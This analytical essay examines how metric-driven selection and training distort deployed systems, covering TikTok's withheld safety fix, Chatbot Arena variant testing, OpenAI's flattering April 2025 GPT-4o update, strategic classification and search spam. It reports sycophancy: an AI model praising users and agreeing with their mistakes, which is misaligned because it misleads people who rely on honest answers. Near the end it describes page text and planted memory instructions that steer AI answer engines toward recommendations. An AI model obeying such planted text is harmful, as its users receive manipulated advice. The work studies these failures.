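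Sessions per user is also the metric that Kohavi and colleagues recommended to Bing as a sign of satisfaction, and it would have exposed Bing's bug. It suits a search engine because people who get bad results stop coming back. At Facebook, the same metric counted against the stronger safety change. On a social network, someone may enjoy a false or hateful post and return for more while other people are harmed.

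In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendations to break up concentrations of potentially harmful videos, but it withheld the change from a control group of 10 percent of its US users, about 15 million people at the time. A confidential company document described the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and core metrics, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026). The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok said it was deeply committed to users' safety and well-being.

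Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that the test lasted up to a year and measured whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how well the app kept people coming back. The control group was therefore a holdout. Long holdouts can reveal slow harms, but when the change is a safety feature, the people in them go without its protection while the company waits for the result.

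TikTok withheld the safety feature from 10 percent of users to measure any loss of engagement, and gave it to everyone else. The case therefore doesn't show a selection loop rejecting a safety feature. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), two senators asked TikTok for the results, the metrics, the number of minors involved and the names of those who approved the test. They also asked whether it had ever dropped or altered a safety feature because of its effect on engagement. The answers would help to show whether TikTok would have withdrawn this feature if engagement had fallen.

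The decision was clearly the company's, since according to the document the protections did not apply to the teenager's account "by design". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *TikTok Withholds Algorithmic Safety Feature, Exposing Millions to Harmful Content* (2026) nevertheless calls it an "AI-driven decision". The company decided which users would go without the safety change, although software selected the videos they saw. A comparison of group averages can't show whether the change would have prevented any particular death.

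### Selection can reward what training ignores

People at Facebook and TikTok could see the tradeoff they were making. But a firm that repeatedly selects variants by A/B test can also favor a variant because it changes users, without anyone noticing, even if the model has no incentive to change them.

Ana, from the earlier example, has a 20 percent chance of clicking on a photograph, a 10 percent chance of clicking on the first jab at cyclists she sees, and a 30 percent chance of clicking on each later jab. Suppose the firm tests two versions against each other. One shows her a photograph every day, and the other, because of a quirk in its settings, shows her a jab every day.

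| Length of test | Expected clicks, photographs | Expected clicks, jabs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.20 | 0.10 | Photographs |
| 2 days | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| 14 days | 2.80 | 4.00 | Jabs |

In a two-week test, the firm will choose the version that changed Ana's tastes, although nobody designed or trained either version to do that. A longer test is not always safer. It gives the firm more time to detect regret if the metric is satisfaction, but if the metric is clicks, it gives a version that changes users' tastes more time to gain clicks from the change.

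Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this effect by adding their outer loop to the game in which defecting increases a learner's reward immediately and cooperating increases it by more in the next round. Learners trained only on their current reward almost always learned to defect, as intended. With the outer loop, many populations learned to cooperate, although the loop selected learners only by their reward in the latest round. Steady cooperators get more reward per round than steady defectors, so the loop kept copying them even though each learner's own training pushed it toward defecting.

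Larger populations and more frequent selection strengthened the effect. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to cooperate, and selection then spreads it. Cooperation emerged even when the researchers selected after every round, so the outer loop did not need to add up rewards over time. The researchers suggest this is because a learner cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is already receiving the benefit. A firm could make the same mistake by comparing only the last day of a two-week test. By then Ana prefers jabs to photographs, and the comparison leaves out the loss from the first jab.

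Their simulated news feed had 20 recommenders, which the outer loop judged by how accurately they predicted clicks. A recommender could become more accurate by shifting users' interests or by driving away users who were hard to predict, and selection sped up both changes. This effect appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent. Among weaker ones, those under selection changed users less than those without it. A firm could therefore find no such effect when testing its early models and encounter it only after the models improve.

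No one knows how often an outer loop supplies such an incentive on real platforms. The outer loop in these experiments copied winners far more often than a product team launches a new version. Firms also choose among versions that differ in many ways, so larger differences may obscure a small advantage from changing users.

### The best of 27 chatbots

Firms also select variants by their scores on other organizations' metrics. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one with an 11-point lead just under 52 percent.

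In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues argued that this inflates scores, because the highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than a single one. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

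The researchers supported the argument with a simulation and an experiment. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the simulation: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In the experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

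LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. By LMArena's own analysis, pre-release testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain fades as new votes come in. LMArena also pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports that simulating many identical submissions produced an effect one-tenth as large as the paper claimed.

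Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the variants' true scores differ. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is a plausible amount of noise for identical models with 3,000 votes each. But companies test variants that differ. The best of 27 variants is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean. That is a gain of about 10 points if the variants are separated only by noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 40 points if their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

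If the organizers pool new votes with the old ones, the 11-point error falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. The gain from choosing a variant that voters really prefer doesn't shrink, because the new voters prefer it too.

LMArena is therefore right that selecting among identical models has a small and temporary effect, and that the simulation by Singh and colleagues can't show how much Meta gained. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is also close to what chance would produce, given their margins of error. Singh and colleagues are right that publishing only the best of many scores biases the result upward, and that a company with 27 attempts has an advantage over one with a single attempt. Neither side published the scores of Meta's 27 variants, which would show how large that advantage was.

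Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test many variants, but LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could do so if there was capacity. LMArena promised to state this more explicitly. It also promised that if a model's maker had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Waiting for new votes addresses the noise in the score. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a company could test at once, for example to three, which would also reduce the advantage of having more attempts.

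A lasting gain in votes may not be a real improvement. According to The Decoder, LMArena considers helping models optimize for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". Choosing the variant that Arena voters like best is not metric gaming if the goal is to please them. But if the votes are meant to measure general usefulness, a variant could win them with a style that appeals in a quick comparison but helps nobody, and it would keep its lead in new votes from the same kind of comparison.

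Singh and colleagues found some evidence of such a mismatch, though from training rather than selection. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The extra data helped little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the Arena itself. A direct test would compare how well people do real tasks with the variant that wins on the Arena and with those it beat.

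## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it praise users excessively and agree with them when it should have objected. AI researchers call this sycophancy. The update conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. As Fortune reported, the document said the assistant was there to help users, not flatter them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

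The goal was therefore on record before the failure. The proxies were users' ratings, their choices between answers and how often they came back. OpenAI and The New York Times have each described how the company used these proxies to train the model and choose which version to release.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

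An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the thumbs signal counts for 20 percent of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points lower overall. At 40 percent, it scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of training that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With β = 5, a model that flattered in 20 percent of its answers before training would do so in about 3 percent under the first weighting and 40 percent under the second.

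Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experts try the model in what it calls "vibe checks", and then runs a small A/B test. The A/B test compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The April update did well on the automated tests and in the A/B test, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

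OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes in more detail how OpenAI chose among versions of the update. Engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, and OpenAI narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these finalists, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come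 back to it daily, according to four employees.

The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Users complained immediately after the launch. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

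OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. But GG was also too flattering, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. The company kept GG because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in math, science and coding.

The two accounts agree that training gave too much weight to answers users liked. They differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. A Slack channel about sycophancy suggests the warning was more specific, although the team could have discussed the problem there without recording it as a test result.

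In explaining the launch, OpenAI emphasizes the lack of a sycophancy test and mentions usage as one metric among several. Hill and Valentino-DeVries emphasize growth, and report that the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure by April. OpenAI also described the restored version as "more balanced" but didn't mention that it, too, was overly flattering.

### Removing one loop at a time

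Nobody can rerun the launch with one component held fixed, but we can consider counterfactuals. Suppose first that OpenAI had trained the same final candidate models with the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then picked one at random instead of using an A/B test. The result would depend on how much the candidates differed.

If there were five finalists and their A/B scores were normally distributed, the winner would on average score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between a version's A/B score and its rate of flattery was 0.5, choosing the winner would raise the expected rate of flattery by 0.58 standard deviations. If the finalists' rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, selection would add only about 1.2 points, and a random pick would have been nearly as bad. With a standard deviation of 10 points, selection would add 5.8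 points.

A sycophancy score for each finalist would largely settle this. OpenAI has not published these scores or the exact number of finalists, and it has not said which finalists were trained with the thumbs reward.

OpenAI gave the favorable A/B test result as its reason for overruling its testers, so without the test it might have held HH back. The test may therefore have influenced the decision to release the model more than it influenced how flattering the model was.

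If OpenAI had run its A/B tests on versions trained without the thumbs reward, the result would have depended on how flattering those versions already were. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of several answers does not create flattery but amplifies it if flattering answers are overrepresented among the high scorers. The same reasoning applies to picking among versions.

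GG provides some evidence, because it came out before the update that introduced the thumbs reward and was already too flattering. But its training probably used other signals of users' approval. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to an internal shift toward user feedback. According to the full version of this Wall Street Journal article, reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices.

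Early versions trained heavily in this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people on Chatbot Arena loved them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

GG therefore shows that ChatGPT could become too flattering without the thumbs reward, but not that A/B selection was responsible. To test whether it was, OpenAI would have to train several versions with the April training method but without that reward, put them through the same A/B tests and measure the winner's sycophancy. It may already have some of the data, because it often tests adjustments to training separately before combining them, but it has not published those results.

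Those separate tests also complicate the thought experiment. If the thumbs reward was included in the update because it did well in an earlier test, the selection loop helped choose the reward that the training loop used. Removing all selection, not just the final A/B test, might then have removed the thumbs reward too.

Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a later study at Meta, gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. On average, the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in ChatGPT. The messages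 were designed to invite agreement, so these figures don't show how much memory contributed in April 2025, which could be tested by running HH with its memory switched off.

On the public evidence, HH's extra flattery most likely came from training, and OpenAI released HH mainly because of the A/B test result. The first conclusion rests largely on OpenAI's own investigation, since the explanation in The New York Times also came from teams inside the company.

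### Users' approval in both loops

Users rewarded flattery during training by pressing thumbs-up, and helped HH win the A/B test by preferring its answers and returning more often. Nothing suggests that they changed their behavior to influence later versions, so this was not outside adaptation. But neither training nor the A/B test would have favored flattery if users had approved of answers only for their usefulness.

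This also explains why the A/B test failed as a check on training. Unlike Cursor's coding tests, it measured user approval, which training had already rewarded, so a version that had learned to win approval by flattery was likely to do well.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgments about chatbot answers. On Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28.4 percent of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8 percent and equally agreeable in the rest. A liking for flattery doesn't fully explain this preference, because much of it was for appropriate agreement, for instance with a correct factual claim.

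But the gap on Chatbot Arena grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points for moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading system classified as invalid. In a dataset from five countries, designed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. So the preference depends on who is judging and what they are judging.

Even a modest preference for agreement can matter once a company optimizes for it. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. On 30 to 40 percent of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a larger number of samples made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the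 others.

They also conjecture that raters favor agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. OpenAI could test the conjecture by having other people rate the same answers.

The A/B test may also have been too short. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them when they are repeated. However, the users who complained publicly may not have been typical, and others may have continued to like HH.

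A longer test that counted return visits might not have helped. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, someone who comes back every day in distress counts as a success on a measure of daily return.

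### Whether OpenAI removed the cause

OpenAI used a different reward to train GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

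Training can therefore reduce sycophancy, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The sycophancy score is also a proxy. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepted that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term, but worried that training against obvious flattery would, in the longer term, produce flattery that people don't notice.

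Many users disliked the change. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to the announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its community forum. In October, Altman promised a version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

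The same month, an update reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The addendum also introduced a test for emotional reliance. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, a target Platformer also reported.

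In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. His memo gave the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as an example of where OpenAI should be. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful.

OpenAI had therefore added a direct penalty for sycophancy and tests to detect it, but it was still pursuing users' approval and daily use. Whether the new checks are strong enough depends on how much weight OpenAI now gives each signal, which it has not disclosed.

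OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, partly because it had difficulty containing the model's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. In June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If those records include the other finalists' test results, they could show whether HH was unusually flattering or about as flattering as the versions it beat.

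## Creators, spammers and search marketers who adapt to ranking signals

Website owners and creators often study what a system rewards and change what they publish to benefit from it, whereas the ChatGPT users who rewarded flattery probably weren't trying to influence later versions of the model.

### When adapting pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor, but parents who learn that the school counts books can buy some that nobody will read.

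The model is a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each applicant. An applicant with features x then chooses new features y, at a cost of c(x, y):

best response = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so going from rejection to acceptance gains 2. An applicant facing rejection will therefore change if a route to acceptance costs less than 2, and otherwise do nothing.

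Suppose a search engine puts a page in its top results if at least 100 other sites link to it. A place there is worth $2,000 to the page's owner, and links cost $40 each. An owner whose page has 70 links will buy 30 more for $1,200, but one whose page has 40 won't spend the $2,400 needed for another 60. Every page that starts with at least 51 links will reach the top results.

If only pages that earn at least 100 links without buying any deserve a place, the search engine can correct for bought links by raising the threshold to 149. A page with 99 links now needs 50 more, which cost as much as the place is worth, so its owner doesn't buy them. A page with 100 links needs 49, and its owner buys them for $1,960. The results are accurate again, but a deserving site has spent nearly all that its place is worth on links. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this burden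 on deserving applicants and adds that a rule can also be unfair when some groups can adapt more easily than others.

Spammers may be such a group. If they can generate links for $10 each, a spammer who starts with none can reach 149 for $1,490. Keeping that spammer out takes a threshold of 200, which also excludes honest pages that earned as many as 150 links. The search engine would do better with a signal that is hard for spammers to fake. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message that links to malware, where removing the link would defeat the spammer's purpose. On spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little.

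Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution can learn a rule whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the best possible against applicants who adapt. They don't consider secrecy a reliable alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

The model makes people's responses too abrupt. In the example, every page with 100 to 148 links buys enough to reach exactly 149, while a page with 99 buys none. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* shows that the standard assumptions produce such jumps in the behavior of whole populations, and notes that these jumps often don't appear in real data.

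### Creators who choose both quality and clickbait

Unread books do nothing for a child's education, but some responses to a ranking rule are real improvements. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement in either way. Each creator chooses an amount of quality q and an amount of clickbait g. In the simplest version:

- engagement score = q + g
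- user's enjoyment = q − g/t + α
- creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, α is the user's enjoyment of a post made with no effort, and γ, which is below 1, is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality. The platform excludes posts that would give the user negative enjoyment. It shows the highest-scoring post that remains, and its creator earns 1.

Clickbait takes less effort than quality to raise the score, so creators use as much of it as users will put up with. To add more, they have to add quality to compensate. With t = 1 and α = 1, a post can contain 1 unit of clickbait with no quality, but 1.5 units of clickbait require 0.5 units of quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and clickbait takes some effort to produce, posts with more clickbait have at least as much quality as posts with less.

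With two creators, the equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy, is easy to work out. Each creator's spending is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the higher spender wins. If clickbait is free, all the spending goes on quality, and the higher of the two amounts averages 0.67. The same calculation for other cases gives these averages:

| Ranking rule | Quality of the post shown | User's enjoyment |
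|---|---|---|
| Engagement, clickbait free | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 0 | 1 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When clickbait takes more effort to produce, quality falls because creators have less effort left to put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would no longer have to work out what the formula rewards. The table also shows that better posts don't always make users better off. When clickbait takes no effort, creators add enough of it to cancel all the enjoyment, and users would be happier with randomly chosen posts that took no effort to make. Ranking by quality would be best for users, but platforms usually can't observe quality directly.

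Some of these results depend on users being alike. If users differ widely in their tolerance for clickbait, each creator may aim at a separate group and invest little in quality. Ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. In a related version of the model with two kinds of user, ranking by engagement sometimes serves users better than choosing content at random.

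Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between quality and clickbait with a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds. They measured clickbait by the anger of the post's author and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This supports the theory only modestly, because anger may attract likes without improving quality.

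### Why tests miss the response

A company that tested such a ranking rule on fixed posts would miss the harm, which comes from the posts that creators make afterwards. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why A/B tests rarely detect it either. Creators take time to respond, as with the Roblox thumbnails, and a company can't easily split them into separate test groups. To keep the groups apart, it would have to show each group's posts to only some of its users.

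If the test groups share an audience, they compete for the same places in the ranking. Suppose a company adds 0.2 to the scores of half its creators. Their posts move above the others and get more replies. Adding 0.2 to everyone's score would leave the order unchanged, so the test would have measured an advantage that disappears at full launch.

Hron and colleagues propose simulating the creators before launch. In their "exposure game", each creator places a post as a point in a space of tastes, and the chance that a user sees it is

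exp(match / τ) / sum of exp(match / τ) over all posts

A higher τ spreads attention more evenly, as happens when a platform shows people unfamiliar posts to learn what they like. Suppose a post about cycling matches Ana's tastes at 1.0 and a post with broad appeal matches them at 0.6. With τ = 0.1, Ana sees the cycling post 98 percent of the time, but with τ = 1 she sees it only 60 percent of the time. Creators then gain less from serving her special interest, so they move toward the average taste. The simulations, using data on film ratings and music listening, showed this clustering. A platform that experiments more to find varied content could therefore end up with less variety.

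The audit assumes that creators know how their posts will score and can place them wherever they like, so it shows what a rule encourages better than it predicts how far creators will adapt to it.

### Learning from likes

People can also adapt without any strategy, by repeating what others responded to. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyzes an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter raised the relevance scores of posts by randomly chosen users, which brought them more likes, reposts and replies. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of one additional reaction.

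Receiving one more reaction led people to spend an average of 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over two weeks. They also posted more and reacted more to other people's posts. Most people barely changed, but the most responsive 1 percent each added more than 2.12 minutes. If everyone received one more reaction, this group would supply at least 15 percent of the extra time. A platform's content could therefore change substantially even if most people ignore what the platform rewards.

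The experiment measured activity, not tone. William Brady and colleagues addressed tone in 2021, when they reported that Twitter users whose outrage attracts likes and shares learn to express more of it. This resembles reinforcement learning, but the learner is a person, and the reward comes from other people. It could happen in a chronological feed too. A ranking system strengthens it if outrage gets more exposure and therefore more likes. (A later section covers language models that researchers train to win audiences.)

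In 2018, Facebook changed its feed to reward comments and reshares. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, then warned that the feed was boosting junk and divisive content. They also reported that the change led to more negative political messaging in Poland. Hron and colleagues cite both cases as examples of people tailoring content to an algorithm. But Peretti's complaint was about what the feed promoted, so only the Polish case is direct evidence that anyone changed what they published. Even that case rests on a before-and-after comparison, which cannot rule out other changes in Polish politics as the cause.

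### Search spam and Google's countermeasures

Adaptation is easier to document in search, because outsiders can save the results and repeat the same search later. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) did this for 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones", between August 2022 and September 2023. They counted pages with affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when readers click or buy. These links are legitimate, but they give the site a reason to seek a high rank without testing the products.

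| Source of the pages | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Large sample of the web | 2.35% |
| ChatNoir, a simple research search engine | 18% |
| Google, through the privacy service Startpage | 29% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Bing | 42% |

Optimization accounts for only part of the large gap between the web as a whole and Google's results. People who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison because it received the same searches and few marketers would optimize for it. But it searched a smaller collection with a cruder method, so the remaining gap gives only a rough estimate of what optimization adds.

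On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text, but the researchers could not use these averages to predict the rank of any one page.

Changes over time are better evidence of the cause. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of an update to Google's ranking, and affiliate pages then slowly regained ground until the next update. Adaptation by outsiders would produce this pattern, since the losses followed Google's updates and the recovery happened between the announced ones. Google may also have made unannounced changes between those updates, which would weaken this inference.

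Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's results had improved somewhat by the end of the year, as measured by affiliate spam. Bing's improved more, from a worse starting point. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 percent. While the companies were containing this visible form of spam, the vocabulary of the pages became less varied on all the search engines over the same year.

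Google continued to release spam updates in 2026, with the second of the year in June (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*) and a third in August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*). A fourth began in late September and took two weeks to roll out, whereas the previous few had taken two days (Schwartz, 2026, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*). The number of updates does not show whether Google is getting better at stopping spam.

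Google's current policies also prohibit newer methods, such as producing many pages, with generative AI or by hand, mainly to manipulate rankings, and buying expired domains to exploit their reputation. Bevendorff and colleagues had already found spam on sites that new owners had probably bought or hijacked.

### Content written for AI answer engines

AI answer engines search the web and write a reply that cites some of the pages they found. Marketers now try to get their pages into these replies, a practice called generative engine optimization. The best-known claim about it is that it can increase visibility by up to 40 percent. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) traces the figure to an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 five web pages for each question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's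 share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3 to 27.2 percent.

The experiment supplied the page to the model, so it doesn't show that a search would have found the page. The five shares add up to 100 percent, so a page can gain share only if others lose it. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-place page's share rose by 115 percent and the first-place page's share fell by 30 percent.

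*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewriting on about 1,900 questions and product searches. Most methods had little effect, and by Martinez's count, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject showed a significant gain. Moving a page higher in the list that the model reads helped far more, and the gains from either approach shrank as more competitors adopted it.

Rewriting can even backfire, because a page has to pass several steps:

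chance of citation = chance that the engine searches × chance that it finds the page × chance that it cites a page it has found

Suppose these chances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the engine cites the page in 3 percent of its answers. If a rewrite raises the last chance to 0.36 but lowers the second to 0.15, the citation rate falls to 2.7 percent. Martinez reports a similar result from SAGEO Arena, a test that includes the search step and uses 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body of a page reduced its final citations by about 6 percent.

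*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) compared how often working engines cited different pages of the same website. Pages with the features consultants most often recommend, such as question-and-answer blocks and summary boxes, were not cited more often than pages without them. At equal rank, they were cited slightly less often. These are correlations, and pages on the same site may differ in other ways.

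People who report that a tactic worked can also mistake general growth for its effect. In one case in Martinez's survey, Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied a website that had optimized some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the pages it had not optimized also rose, to 3.5 times. A more careful analysis estimated that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82, and a cautious check could not rule out chance.

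Some pages contain text meant to steer the model toward a recommendation rather than inform a reader, and such text has had larger effects in experiments. Martinez reports that Nestaas and colleagues used it to raise the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0 to 59.4 percent. Pfrommer and colleagues moved a product up by about three places in a Perplexity model's answers. Both teams used controlled pages, and the AI products have since changed, so the figures show that the weakness existed but not how common such attacks are or how well they work now.

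A related tactic is to put an instruction in an assistant's memory to treat a website as an authority in future conversations. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google ai search spam policy* (2026) calls this "recommendation poisoning". It also describes a BBC journalist who used similar tricks to make Google's AI answers name him the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist. His demonstration used an obscure question, on which few other pages would contradict a planted claim.

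The old wording of Google's spam definition, quoted by Search Engine Land, mentioned only manipulation of rankings. On May 15, 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI responses in Search. The change applied existing rules to AI answers and created no new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

### Whether "adversarial" fits both spammers and creators

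The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law covers any outside party with its own goal, whether a spammer or a creator who ends each post with a provocation. Hardt and colleagues avoid the ordinary implication that an adversary wants the other side to fail. They define gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage. They also reject earlier models in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because a good student and a good college both benefit from an admission.

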